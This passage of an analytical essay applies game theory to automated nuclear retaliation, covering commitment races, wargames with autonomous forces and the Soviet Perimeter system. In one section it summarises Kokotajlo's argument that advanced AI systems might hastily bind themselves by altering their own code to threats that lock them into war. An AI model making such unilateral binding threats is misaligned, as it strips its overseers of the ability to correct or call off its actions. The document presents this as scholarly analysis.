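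Fonseca, Müller and Normann tested the game with announced timing in *Endogenous Timing in Duopoly* (2006). A substantial share of players chose to produce late, although in theory nobody should. Producing early was not clearly the better choice, given how players behaved once the order was fixed. This fits the earlier finding that many followers punish a greedy leader. But a player who waited risked only a smaller profit, whereas a government that let its rival automate first might expect to lose territory or face a first strike, so it could well be less willing to wait than the students in the experiment were.

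### Commitments that cross in the post

Schelling described how two sides can unintentionally commit themselves to incompatible positions. In his example, a buyer and a seller are haggling over a house by letter, and either can win by being the first to make a binding final offer. The offer binds its author as soon as he signs it, but the other person learns of it only when the letter arrives. If each signs before receiving the other's letter, both are bound to offers that can't be reconciled, and there is no sale.

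Baliga and Sjöström's real-world example is the 1962 war between China and India. In 1958 and 1959, both countries began pushing forces into remote, mostly empty border areas. Neither wanted a war, but both governments had domestic political reasons to look firm. In India, critics faulted Prime Minister Jawaharlal Nehru for having befriended China while it repressed Tibet. Once the soldiers were in place, neither side felt able to withdraw them. No machine was involved, and the incidents took several years to turn into a war. Two automated rules with the same incompatible instructions would leave less time to find a way out.

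Attempts to commit can also fail, and Baliga and Sjöström describe two models of this problem. In Vincent Crawford's 1982 model, players make incompatible demands before they learn how much they would lose by backing down, and there are typically several equilibria. In 2008, Tore Ellingsen and Topi Miettinen added a small penalty for trying to commit and a chance that the attempt fails. Baliga and Sjöström report that this leaves a single equilibrium, in which both players always try to claim everything.

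More reliable commitments make agreement less likely. Suppose each attempt to commit to taking the whole prize succeeds nine times in ten, and the two sides share the prize equally if neither is committed. If B's opponent succeeds, B gets nothing whether it tries to commit or not. If the opponent fails, B gets half the prize by holding back but can expect 95 percent of it by trying. Overall, B expects 5 percent of the prize by holding back and 9.5 percent by trying, so it tries as long as the drawbacks of the attempt are worth less to it than 4.5 percent of the prize. Its opponent reasons the same way, and they clash 81 percent of the time. If attempts succeeded 99 times in 100, they would clash 98 percent of the time.

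This calculation assumes that a clash leaves each side with nothing, which is no worse than giving in to a claim for everything. In a nuclear dispute, a clash is much worse than giving in. If B thought A's attempt was very likely to succeed, B would be foolish to make an incompatible one. The danger would be greatest if each government believed its rival's attempt was likely to fail, or didn't know about it.

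Baliga and Sjöström reach a less gloomy result by assuming that neither side knows the other's cost of issuing a challenge. Each challenges only if its own cost is low enough. In one of their examples, each has a 20 percent chance of challenging, so the two collide only 4 percent of the time, even though neither can revoke a challenge. Whether two states would race to automate therefore depends on how many governments would find automation attractive. If the risks deter most leaders, as Schwartz and Horowitz expect, a collision would be unlikely.

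### Commitment races

Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues more generally that agents that choose actions only for their expected consequences give in to credible threats, because by then giving in is their best choice. They also threaten others they expect to give in. Each agent therefore wants to commit before it learns what the other has committed to, which pushes both to act before they have thought enough. The essay is mainly about advanced AI systems, but its logic applies to any two players who can bind themselves.

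The order in which the players learn things matters, and the calendar matters only because it affects that order. If A activates its rule on Monday and B, not having heard of it, activates an incompatible rule on Friday, B acts as if it were first, and the two rules will collide.

Kokotajlo describes two AI systems that each resolve to punish bullies heavily. They use different formulas for a fair division, so a demand that seems reasonable to one counts as bullying to the other. When they meet many years later, they are locked into all-out war. Retaliation rules could clash in the same way. A might write a rule against any armed patrol in the strip while B writes one against any interference with its patrols, and both governments could sincerely call their rules defensive.

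*The Commitment Races problem* also answers several objections. One is that intelligent agents would foresee the disaster and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that they would first have to learn and think more, which would put them at a disadvantage in the race. Another objection is that brutal threats and destructive fights are fairly rare among people today. He answers that an AI system could make a devastating commitment just by altering its code, could prove it more easily than a person could, and might care less about its reputation. A third objection is that an agent foolish enough to commit so hastily would fall for many other bad arguments and be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes so but would not count on it. He also says he is not certain that the problem is a big one.

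The objection about thinking ahead seems stronger for two nuclear states than for Kokotajlo's AI systems. B still has human leaders, who can wait, ask questions and decide that the strip isn't worth a collision. Proving a commitment is also much harder for states than he expects it to be for AI systems. Both differences weaken the reward for committing first, but they don't remove the danger, because a rule that B cannot verify will still fire.

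A waiting period would help. If each state announced its list some months before the live date and could still change it, both would have time to find the incompatible entries. But a state would be tempted to keep its project secret if it expected its rival to use those months to finish first, or if it feared an early strike.

### What wargames have tested

The American research organization RAND described the best-known wargame on automated forces in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. The game dealt with conventional forces in a future East Asia where China was dominant and the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance against it. In RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), Wong says everyone had AI and autonomous systems, so the game did not compare a side that automated with one that did not.

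The sides did use their systems differently. According to an account of the game from the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese institution, China left many battlefield decisions to machines but still had many people on its ships and submarines. The United States and Japan mostly kept decisions with humans and sent unmanned systems forward.

In one important exception, American and Japanese ships held a large exercise around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, after the United States had launched a cyberattack on a Chinese aircraft carrier. The ships set their missile defences to operate fully autonomously. RAND reports that players used such settings to signal resolve. China watched the exercise but neither backed down nor made a matching change.

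China then followed its AI's advice and sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port. The move bewildered the American players, who saw no point in it, and the blockade failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship. When the United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, China shot down some of their unmanned aircraft. The allies responded by sinking a crewed Chinese submarine, which caused the first deaths of the game. Wong recalls that "it was a different game after that." China fired missiles at the allied fleets, which suffered losses and withdrew, and China declared victory. The Americans said they would have considered attacking China's carriers if play had continued.

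RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. It judged escalation less likely when humans make the decisions and machines do the fighting, and most likely when machines make the decisions and humans are exposed to attack. According to the Sasakawa account, the allies' cautious arrangement also left the initiative to China.

This is thin evidence about how B would reply to an automated rule. The autonomous missile defences protected ships and were not tied to any demand, so China could ignore them without losing anything. In terms of the running example, D was close to zero, and a B in that position has no reason to automate in reply. China's later machine-guided moves did impose something on the allies, who responded with force ordered by humans. But this was one run of one scenario, and it might have gone differently with other players. Nobody in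 it faced a retaliation rule that could not be called off.

A later exercise came closer to an experiment by varying what players knew about their rival. *Algorithmic Stability* reports crisis games that the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington held in 2023. The 29 players each had at least ten years of experience in national security. They led an imaginary nuclear state whose ally was in a dispute with a nuclear rival. Some players, chosen at random, received an intelligence estimate of the rival's AI capabilities, while the others were told that these were unknown.

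In the first round, each player chose three responses from a list of 24. The two groups' choices did not differ significantly, and over 60 percent of the players in each group combined several kinds of pressure, such as diplomacy and military measures. However, the players who lacked information about the rival's AI talked more about opening diplomatic channels. They also worried that the rival's systems might misread their surveillance flights.

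With only 29 players, the games could have missed a moderate difference. The AI in the scenario also mostly helped human leaders analyse information. The organizers had scripted the rival to escalate no matter what the players did, so no player could have deterred it by making a commitment.

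## Whether moving first pays for the automating state

A wants the largest concession that B will make without resisting. In the running example, this largest safe demand is 7 if B can copy A's automation cheaply, because B would respond to any higher demand by automating too. It is 12 if copying is expensive, because B would respond to any higher demand by striking early.

These figures hold only if A's rule never fires by mistake. If the rule has a 5 percent chance of firing at B even after B complies, B loses another 2 on average by complying, and each limit falls by 2.

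| B's alternative to complying | Highest demand B accepts, no false alarms | With a 5 percent risk of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Defy the live rule | 20 | 18 |
| Automate, dear | 19 | 17 |
| Strike early | 12 | 10 |
| Automate, cheap | 7 | 5 |

The largest safe demand is now 5 against a cheap copier and 10 against a dear one.

### Committing or waiting

Suppose the system costs A 1 to build, and an accidental war would hurt A as much as B, so the 5 percent risk of war lowers A's expected payoff by another 2. If A gains exactly what B gives up, its net gain is 2 when the system is cheap for B to copy and 7 when it is expensive.

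But if A left its leaders in charge, a 5 percent chance of human retaliation would let it enforce a demand of 2. A therefore gains from automation only if the safe demand is above 5, the sum of the 3 that the rule costs and the 2 A could have had anyway. Against a rival with high copying costs, committing leaves A better off by 5. Against one with low copying costs, A breaks even, so mild sanctions would make waiting the better choice.

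Even a demand of 5 or 10 is safe only if B believes A will stick to it, since A could demand 18 after the live date. To collect either amount, A has to write the limit into the rule and let B check it while B can still copy or strike.

Moving first looks better for A if it values the prize more than B does. Suppose the disputed strip is full of A's citizens, and A values it at 10 while B values it at 4. Automation then leaves A with a net value of 7, even if B can easily copy it. But a state that cares this much might be willing to fight for the strip anyway, and would then have little need for automated retaliation.

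Fear of coming second is a weaker reason for A to hurry than it seems. If B automated first, A could copy B's system, losing 1 to build it and 4 from the combined accident risk, for a total of 5. If A complied with B's rule instead, it would lose whatever B demanded plus 2 from false alarms, so B could safely demand no more than 3. Even if B could build cheaply, it would spend that much on its system before counting its own accident risk. A's low building cost, which makes leading attractive, also protects A if B leads, provided A discovers B's project early enough to respond.

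### How A comes to ask too much

A may not know whether copying is cheap or expensive for B. It can safely demand 5, which B will accept either way, and end up with 2. If A demands 10 and copying is expensive, B accepts and A ends up with 7. If copying is cheap, B builds its own rule and A gets nothing. A has spent 1 on its system and now faces a 10 percent risk of accidental war, so it loses 5.

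If t is the chance that copying is dear for B, demanding 10 is worth

7t − 5(1 − t) = 12t − 5

The bold demand is worth more than 2 on average when t is above about 58 percent. If A puts t at 75 percent, the bold demand is worth 4 on average, twice as much as the safe one. A would then make the bold demand and accept a one-in-four chance that two automated rules end up facing each other, so a government can overreach without having misjudged anything.

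If A has misjudged t and the true value is 40 percent, A loses 0.2 on average by making the bold demand, when it could have had 2 by waiting.

Asking B whether it can easily copy A's automation won't tell A much. If B would find copying hard, it could halve the demand it faces by passing for a rival that would find it easy, so B will say that copying is easy either way. A would learn more from something B could produce only if copying were easy for it, such as a working prototype.

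A can also misjudge how well it has protected its system. Suppose copying is expensive for B, and A believes that an early strike by B would succeed only one time in four. A would then conclude that striking is never worthwhile for B and raise its demand to 17, the next limit in the table. If the true chance is one in two, B would lose 19 by complying but only 15.5 by striking, so it attacks.

### Which signals should trigger retaliation

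A also has to decide what its rule should react to. Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky's model of uncertain attribution, used earlier to explain the choice of false flags, also covers a defender that fixes its retaliation policy in advance. The defender could do this through a military doctrine that penalizes commanders who depart from the policy, or by letting commanders respond without asking permission. The United States has moved in this direction by delegating many decisions about cyber retaliation to the head of its Cyber Command.

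Unlike A in the coin game, the defender in this model is willing to retaliate, and hesitates only because it might hit someone innocent. Once an attack has taken place, it weighs only the benefit of punishing the culprit against the harm of a mistake. If it sets its policy beforehand, it can also count the attacks that the policy will prevent. In the model, this extra reason to retaliate after a given signal is the product of three things:

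- how many potential attackers are close to being deterred
- how much likelier the signal is after an attack than when nothing has happened
- how much an attack costs the defender.

Baliga and colleagues prove that commitment never makes any attacker attack more often, and in general all of them attack less. It does not follow that the defender should retaliate more after every signal. Their example has one potential attacker, who gets an opportunity to attack half the time. The defender then sees nothing unusual, an ambiguous signal or a clear one, with these probabilities:

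| | Nothing unusual | Ambiguous signal | Clear signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Attack | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The attacker gains either 1/4 or 1 from an attack, with equal probability, and loses 1 if the defender retaliates. The defender loses 1 if attacked. Correct retaliation gives the defender a benefit of either 1/5 or 3/5, again with equal probability, and mistaken retaliation gives it the same benefit minus 1.

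Without commitment, the attacker uses every opportunity. The chance that he has attacked is then 50 percent after an ambiguous signal and 75 percent after a clear one. A defender whose benefit is 3/5 retaliates after either signal, because it needs to be only more than 40 percent sure. A defender whose benefit is 1/5 never retaliates, because it needs to be more than 80 percent sure. Either signal therefore leads to retaliation half the time. Attacking raises the attacker's risk of retaliation by only (1/2 − 1/6) × 1/2, or 1/6, which is less than even the smaller gain of 1/4.

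To deter the attacker with the smaller gain, the defender has to raise that 1/6 to 1/4. Retaliating after ambiguous signals does not help, because they are equally common with and without an attack. The defender's best way to do this is to retaliate after three-quarters of clear signals and ignore ambiguous ones. Nothing in the example can deter the attacker whose gain is 1.

The table compares this policy with a cruder one that retaliates after three-quarters of the signals of each kind. The last two rows and the last column follow from the example's numbers but are not in the paper.

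| | No commitment | Best policy | Tougher after both signals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation after an ambiguous signal | 1/2 | 0 | 3/4 |
| Retaliation after a clear signal | 1/2 | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| Overall chance of an attack | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Chance of retaliating when nobody attacked | 12.5% | 9.4% | 28.1% |
| Defender's average loss | 0.43 | 0.26 | 0.33 |

The tougher policy prevents no more attacks than the best one and leads to three times as many mistaken retaliations. Attacks are rarer under the best policy, so a clear signal of an attack is correct only half the time, down from three-quarters. The defender retaliates by mistake less often than it would without commitment, but these mistakes make up half of its retaliation, up from three-eighths.

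The published version of the paper, like the 2019 working paper, gives the attacker's probability of attacking under commitment as 1/4. This is the overall probability, as in the table, but the paper's figure of 1 for the case without commitment is the probability of an attack once the attacker has an opportunity. Once the attacker has an opportunity, the probability under commitment is 1/2, so commitment halves the number of attacks rather than cutting them by three-quarters.

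The formula implies that extra retaliation does most good against attackers who are easy to identify and close to being deterred, and these are not always the most aggressive rivals. Baliga and colleagues use this to criticize the US Defense Department's 2018 cyber strategy, which concentrated on Russia and China. Threatening a country that will attack whatever happens does little good, and if everyone watches the worst offenders, others can attack with less risk of being identified.

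Commitment can also protect a defender from the side effects of better intelligence. In another of the paper's examples, the United States learns to recognize a piece of code that only North Korean hackers use. When an attack seems to come from North Korea but lacks the code, American officials have more reason to suspect a false alarm, so they retaliate less. Because North Korea knows this, its probability of attacking rises from 1/4 to 1/3. A government that could commit to responding the same way with or without the code would avoid the increase.

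This is a reason for A to keep its list of triggers short. Suppose A removes the ambiguous ones, which lowers the chance that the rule catches a real violation from 50 to 40 percent and the risk of a false alarm from 5 to 2 percent. If copying A's automation is expensive for B, A's largest safe demand rises from 10 to 11.2, because the threat of an early strike limits that demand and B now fears accidents less. Defying the rule becomes less dangerous, but B would still do so only if A demanded more than 15.2. A's expected loss from accidents falls to 0.8, and its net gain rises from 7 to 9.4. The shorter list would be a bad choice if it let B take the strip a little at a time.

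The model does not include the possibility that a rival bombs or copies the defender's system. In the model, a more destructive weapon always helps the defender, partly because the defender can decline to use it when the evidence is weak. A machine without an override can hold back in such cases only if its designers wrote that into its rule.

### Binding the signal and keeping the choice to fight

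An automated retaliation rule is an extreme case of what political scientists call tying hands, which means making it costly to back down later. The usual alternative is to sink costs, for instance by mobilizing troops, to show willingness to fight. Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Signals for Deterrence*, propose a third kind of commitment. Before it knows how much it will care about a dispute, the state binds itself to a rule that sets which costly signal it will send at each level of resolve. When the dispute comes, it must send the prescribed signal, but it remains free to fight or back down.

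They suggest that laws or algorithms could enforce such a rule. The American DEFCON system, which links threat levels to planned states of military readiness, already has some elements of this. During the Cuban missile crisis, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara warned that the Soviets would immediately notice if American forces reduced their alert, and that the alert was using up large amounts of spare parts. An automated system could issue warnings that trigger costly preparations, or even expend ammunition without hurting anyone.

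The binding rule reduces the sacrifice a state must make to signal whether it is resolved. Ordinarily, a resolved state has to sacrifice so much that an unresolved one would not want to imitate it. If a law or a machine prevents imitation, the smallest visible sacrifice is enough. The rule should also require that sacrifice in whichever condition is rarer. A state that is usually resolved should do nothing when it is resolved and make the sacrifice when it is not, so that inaction signals resolve.

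The next table applies the paper's formulas to one of its examples, assuming a 50% chance that the defender is resolved. A resolved defender values the territory at 3 and an unresolved one at 0.8. War lowers the defender's payoff by 1.5, and the defender wins 60% of the time, so only a resolved defender would choose to fight. One in three challengers would attack even if they knew the defender would fight.

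| How the defender signals | Defender's average payoff | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|
| Sinks costs, with no binding rule | 0.78 | 17% |
| Sinks costs under a binding rule | 1.00 | 17% |
| Ties its hands, with a penalty for backing down of at most 0.6 | 0.73 | 29% |
| Ties its hands, with a penalty above 1.02 | 1.15 | 33% |

Tying hands always gives the higher payoff if the state can create a penalty for backing down that is large enough to stop an unresolved defender from bluffing, or to make it fight. With a smaller penalty, the signalling rule always gives the higher payoff, however likely the defender is to be resolved. Sawada and colleagues cite research suggesting that penalties large enough to favour tying hands are rare.

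Tying hands never makes war less likely than the signalling rule does, and usually makes it more likely. Weak penalties allow unresolved defenders to bluff, so challengers test defenders and sometimes end up at war with a resolved one. Strong penalties can make an unresolved defender fight when it would otherwise have conceded. The risk of war is the same under both rules if the penalty deters bluffing without making an unresolved defender fight, or if every challenger can be deterred.

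A machine that A cannot switch off belongs in the last row, which has the highest payoff. But the table leaves out accidents. With these numbers, a 10 percent risk of accidental war whenever the challenger stays away would cancel the machine's advantage over the signalling rule. In a nuclear dispute, where war would be far worse, a much smaller risk would be enough. A false alarm in a signalling system wastes fuel and spare parts, and leads to war only if the other side thinks the preparations are an attack.

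A practical weakness of the proposal is that somebody has to measure the state's resolve honestly, but an unresolved government will want the measurement to come out high. Sawada and colleagues leave to future research the case of a government that can interfere with its own rule.

### When B cannot see clearly what A has done

Moving first may pay only if the follower observes the leader's move perfectly. Bagwell (1995), in *Commitment and observability in games*, concluded that a first mover loses its whole advantage if the follower's observation is even slightly noisy.

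*Perfect versus imperfect observability* (Huck and Müller, 1998) reports an experiment based on a game much like his. The table lists the leader's payoff first.

| | Follower yields | Follower stands firm |
|---|---|---|
| Leader is tough | 4.80, 2.40 | 1.60, 0.80 |
| Leader is modest | 6.40, 3.20 | 3.20, 4.80 |

A follower that can see the leader's choice yields if the leader is tough and stands firm if the leader is modest. The leader therefore chooses to be tough and earns 4.80. If both chose at the same time, the leader would do better by being modest whatever the follower did, and would earn 3.20.

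Suppose the follower's information is wrong 1 percent of the time. If the follower is certain the leader will be tough, it treats any report of modesty as an error and yields anyway. The leader can then get 6.40 by being modest, so the follower's expectation is wrong. If the follower is certain the leader will be modest, it ignores reports of toughness, and the leader has no reason to be tough. Only this second expectation is self-consistent, and under it the leader gets 3.20, the same as if it had not moved first.

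The same logic applies to A. If B were certain that A had automated, B would comply whatever its spies reported, so A could save the cost of the system by pretending to have one.

van Damme and Hurkens (1997), in *Games with Imperfectly Observable Commitment*, replied that this result depends on ruling out mixed strategies, in which players choose at random with fixed probabilities. The game also has an equilibrium in which the leader keeps nearly all of its advantage. With 1 percent noise, the leader is tough 99 percent of the time. A report of modesty is then just as likely to be true as false, and the follower yields after about half of such reports. It always yields after a report of toughness. The leader earns 4.78 on average, and still earns 4.60 if the noise rises to 10 percent. Because the leader is occasionally modest, the follower has a reason to pay attention.

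Huck and Müller's experiment supports the reply. They divided 120 economics students at Humboldt University in Berlin into three groups of 20 leaders and 20 followers, who played five rounds with changing partners. The table shows how many of the 20 leaders in each group chose to be tough.

| Chance that the follower's information is wrong | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 14 |
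| 1% | 13 | 19 |
| 10% | 7 | 14 |

Noise of 10 percent discouraged leaders from being tough at first, much as Bagwell's result would suggest, but most became tough with experience. In the last round with 1 percent noise, 18 of the 20 pairs had a tough leader and a yielding follower. Huck and Müller think that the leaders who faced no noise became bored with such a simple game, which would explain why the number of tough leaders among them did not rise. *Perfect versus imperfect observability* (2000), the published version of the study, also reports no support for Bagwell's prediction among experienced players.

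A nuclear rival would have a harder task than these students, who knew the exact error rate and could open an envelope after each round to learn the truth. B would have to guess how reliable its intelligence was, and A could tamper with the evidence. In the running example, suppose B has let the live date pass and A demands 10 from it. By refusing, B loses an average of 20 if the rule is real but only 2 if it is a bluff, which is the risk it always ran under human control. After allowing for false alarms, B complies only if it thinks there is at least an even chance that the rule is real.

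B also has to pay for its information. *The Fragility of Commitment* (Morgan and Vardy, 2013) shows that in many standard games, a small cost of observing the leader makes the payoffs the same as if nobody could observe it. A follower that believes it knows what the leader has done won't pay to check, and a leader that expects no check has nothing to gain from a visible commitment. *Sequential Contests When the Precision of Observation Is Endogenous* (Pelosse, 2024) finds that contests where the follower can choose how precise a signal to buy have a mixed equilibrium that fully preserves the value of commitment. The disagreement matters less for B than for a firm, since states spend heavily on watching their rivals anyway.

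A might let B verify only part of its rule. Bizzotto, Hinnosaar and Vigier, in *The Limits of Commitment*, study leaders that can bind themselves only to a set of actions and remain free to choose within it. If the available sets are separate ranges, such as demands of 0 to 5 or 5 to 10, the leader's payoff lies between what it would get by moving at the same time as the follower and what it would get with full commitment. With other kinds of sets, the leader can do worse than in any equilibrium of the simultaneous game, so a partly verifiable rule may be worse for A than no rule.

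### Games in which moving second is better

In some games a leader loses even when everybody can see its move perfectly. Suppose A has enough sensors to cover one of two border crossings, and B wants to send troops through undetected. If A places its sensors first and B sees them, B uses the other crossing, whereas A would catch B if B had to choose first. A can limit the damage by committing to place its sensors by a coin toss whose result B cannot see, which catches B half the time. Publishing a list of triggers puts A in the same position as showing B where its sensors are.

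Competition over prices gives a milder example. Suppose two firms have no production costs, and each sells 12 units minus twice its own price plus its rival's price. If they set prices at the same time, each charges 4 and earns 32. If one goes first, it charges about 4.29 and the other responds with about 4.07. The leader then earns about 32.1 and the follower about 33.2. Both earn more than when they set prices at the same time, but each would rather follow than lead.

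The price leader gains by charging more than it otherwise would, because its higher price encourages its rival to charge more too. A is in a similar position if B is arming out of fear. A would then do better to use the first move to commit itself to restraint, for example by accepting inspections that prove it has not automated.

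## The Soviet Perimeter system and the American response

No state appears to have fully automated its nuclear retaliation, as State A does in the basic game. The Soviet Union came closest with Perimeter, a backup system for ordering retaliation if an attack killed the leadership in Moscow. It entered service in January 1985, and Russia still has it. Its Russian nickname, *Mertvaya Ruka*, means "Dead Hand". Perimeter is an imperfect test of the theory because officers probably kept the final decision and the Soviet Union did not tell the United States about it.

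### From warning to launch

From the early 1970s, the Soviet Union planned mainly to retaliate after absorbing an attack, according to the nuclear forces specialist Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?* The order to launch therefore had to survive the attack too. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter of Podvig's book on Russian nuclear weapons, describes how this could happen:

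1. Satellites and radars report a missile attack. The supreme commander issues a *preliminary command*, which connects the communication links and makes a later launch order possible. He probably also authorizes command posts to retaliate without him at this point.
2. Equipment at a central or reserve command post confirms that it has lost contact with the supreme commander.
3. Sensors register nuclear explosions on the country's territory, from seismic shocks and other effects.
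4. If all these conditions hold, officers at the post can order a launch using their own codes.
5. Command rockets take off, carrying radio transmitters instead of warheads. For 20 to 50 minutes they broadcast the order and the codes to the surviving forces. Missiles in silos can then launch without any action by their crews.

Strictly speaking, Perimeter is only the system of command rockets, one of several channels for sending the order, but people often use both "Perimeter" and "Dead Hand" for the whole procedure.

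In *automated mode*, officers make the decision in step 4, while in *automatic mode* the equipment would go straight from step 3 to step 5. Even in automatic mode, the leaders would first have to switch the system on, whereas Kahn's doomsday machine was always on. A surprise attack could leave the system idle if it killed the leaders before they issued the preliminary command. In the running example, if the leaders had a 60 percent chance of acting in time and the rest of the system worked five times in six, the chance of retaliation, q, would be 0.5.

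The separate conditions also protect against false alarms. Suppose that in a crisis each of the first three steps had a 5 percent chance of occurring by mistake. If the mistakes were independent, all three would happen together about once in 8,000 crises. They might not be independent, since a large earthquake could shake the sensors and cut the telephone lines at the same time.

Podvig reports that the command centre of the Soviet rocket forces once issued a preliminary command in error. Only one missile division carried out the procedure and raised its readiness, while the others recognized the mistake.

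Little of this comes from official documents. The book chapter relies heavily on the American expert Bruce Blair and on Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who had worked on Perimeter. Yarynich was also Blair's source on Perimeter, so accounts that seem to confirm each other may all come from Yarynich.

### A backup for dead leaders

In the coin game, A needs a machine because its leaders would not want to retaliate when the moment came. Soviet planners worried instead that their leaders would be dead or unable to get orders to the missiles. Perimeter was meant to ensure that the Soviet Union could retaliate, and it did less to bind a government that might choose not to.

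Perimeter grew out of a real fear of nuclear attack. A speech published by the National Security Archive (2018) and given by Yuri Andropov, then head of the KGB, shows that from 1981 the KGB's main objective was not to miss preparations for a nuclear strike or a real risk of war. American missiles in Europe added to the alarm. Vitalii Kataev, who had worked in the Communist Party's defence department, said that the only possible targets of the new Pershing II missiles were the leaders in Moscow, because the missiles could not reach most of the Soviet arsenal.

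Kataev's remarks come from an interview in *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, a study for the Pentagon by Hines, Mishulovich and Shull (1995). The main interviewee was General Varfolomei Korobushin, a former deputy chief of staff of the rocket forces. He described American flying command posts that could activate launch orders with a recording of the president's voice. He said the Soviet Union developed "a similar but better system" in 1977.

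The United States had also put radio transmitters on some of its missiles in the 1960s. The Soviet Union copied this method of getting an order through and considered automating the decision as well. This resembles the reply discussed earlier, in which B protects its ability to retaliate because it fears a first strike.

Guaranteed retaliation could also calm the side that had it. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) reports that Perimeter's builders wanted to keep Soviet leaders from launching too early. A leader who receives an uncertain warning may feel he must fire within minutes or lose the chance. If he trusts Perimeter to retaliate, he can issue the preliminary command and wait to see whether any warheads explode.

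Soviet officials disagreed about whether their country would have waited to be hit before launching its missiles. In notes that Podvig published on his website, Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces, Gennady Khromov wrote that the order to retaliate could come only after the first nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Khromov had worked with the commission that oversaw the arms industry. But Korobushin said the aim had been to launch as soon as the Soviet Union detected enemy missiles, and that an order took only 13 seconds to reach every launch site. Viktor Surikov, a missile specialist whom Hines interviewed in 1993, said the basic Soviet plan was to strike first, because well-informed leaders did not trust their systems to survive an attack. If Surikov was right, Perimeter did less to calm a crisis than Thompson's account suggests.

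### The automatic mode

Soviet designers planned a version of Perimeter that was much closer to the theory. The leadership would have activated it early in a crisis, and the command rockets would have launched automatically unless an order to stop arrived within a set time. Leaders could therefore cancel the launch after a false alarm, but it would go ahead if they had been killed. According to the book chapter, the Soviet Union rejected this plan because the countdown might be impossible to stop.

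The idea still had supporters. In 1985 Oleg Belyakov, who headed the party department responsible for the military industry, complained in an internal memorandum that a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" had received too little attention. The top leadership would have activated the system in a crisis, and Belyakov added in brackets "with a notification to the adversary", as translated in Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces' *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006). This notification would have avoided the mistake in Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove*, where a Soviet doomsday machine fails to deter anyone because the Soviet leader has not yet announced it.

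The notification would have turned a backup system into a commitment in Schelling's sense, but it would have been hard to time. If the Soviet leaders had given notice before switching the system on, the United States would have had a last chance to attack. If they had switched it on first, they would have had to convince an alarmed opponent within hours that a system it had never seen existed. The book chapter also warns that an opponent can read a move to high alert as preparation for an attack, and the preliminary command would have been part of such a move.

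The testimony about whether anyone built the automatic trigger is contradictory.

| Source | Position | Account of the automatic mode |
|---|---|---|
| Belyakov, 1985 | Party official | A proposal that had received too little attention |
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Retired rocket forces general | In place, but switched on only in a crisis |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Missile specialist | Designed and approved, then rejected and never built |
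| Yarynich | Colonel who worked on Perimeter | People in a protected post took the final decision |
| Viktor Khalin, 2020s | Retired general who worked on Perimeter | Available after modernization, alongside the automated mode |

Korobushin told Hines that light, radioactivity and pressure would trigger the rockets, so there was "no need for anyone to push a button". When asked whether an earthquake might set it off, he replied that the system was not on. Nine months later, Surikov said that he and his staff had designed this trigger, with seismic, light and radiation sensors, and that two senior officials had approved it. But Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the chief of the General Staff, had then turned it down on the advice of Korobushin, a general he trusted.

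Surikov's version fits the other evidence better. It would explain why Belyakov was still complaining in 1985, and it agrees with Yarynich and the book chapter. Korobushin may have exaggerated. He brought up the system to show that an American strategy would have been futile, and that point was stronger if the missiles could launch without a living officer. His interview also survives only as a summary based on notes, so he may have said something less definite.

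### A deterrent that nobody announced

If Perimeter's main purpose was to reassure Soviet leaders and get their orders through, it could work in secret, because a Soviet leader could rely on the backup whether or not the Americans knew about it. This fits Korobushin's answer about deterrence, that the political leadership perhaps had such a concept but the military calculated what forces it needed from scenarios of retaliation. Publicity also carried the risk, described earlier, that the details that made the system convincing would help an enemy attack it. And the Soviet Union may have seen little to gain from publicity, since its threat to answer a nuclear attack was already fairly believable.

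But Perimeter had no effect on American plans because American planners did not know about it. Korobushin had in mind Presidential Directive 59, a 1980 statement of American nuclear strategy. Press reports at the time suggested that it involved early attacks on the Soviet leadership and its command system. He thought Perimeter would have made such attacks useless.

Suppose they believed that killing the Soviet leaders would reduce the chance of retaliation to 5 percent, when Perimeter actually kept it at 50 percent. In the units of the running example, they would have expected to lose 2 from an attack, when the true expected loss was 20. If they had valued the results of the attack at 10, they would have gone ahead. The Soviets might have prevented the attack by revealing Perimeter.

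Perimeter's secrecy also ruled out most of the responses in the theory. The United States could not give way to a rule it had not heard of, look for gaps in it, or attack it before it took effect. It might have automated its own retaliation for other reasons, but not in response to Perimeter.

### What Washington knew, and when

Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) says Western intelligence services had watched one part of Perimeter, the bunker at Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals, since the Cold War. It is unclear how much they understood in the 1980s about the bunker's purpose.

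In an interview in December 1992, Korobushin gave the Pentagon's contractors a first-hand but possibly wrong account of the system. Blair described it publicly in the *New York Times* in October 1993. Hines and his colleagues finished their study in 1995, but the interviews remained classified for years. Burr and Savranskaya (2009) published them in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* and stressed one of the study's main findings, that American analysts had exaggerated Soviet aggressiveness and understated Moscow's fear of an American first strike.

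Even after Blair's article, the news did not reach everyone who could have used it. Thompson found that George Shultz, who was secretary of state when Perimeter entered service, had never heard of it. James Woolsey, who ran the CIA when Blair's article appeared, told him, "I hope to God the Soviets were more sensible than that." Yet specialists had been publishing on the subject since the early 1990s, as ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* pointed out. The theory treats B as one player who either knows about the rule or doesn't, but in a real government an analyst may know about it when a minister does not.

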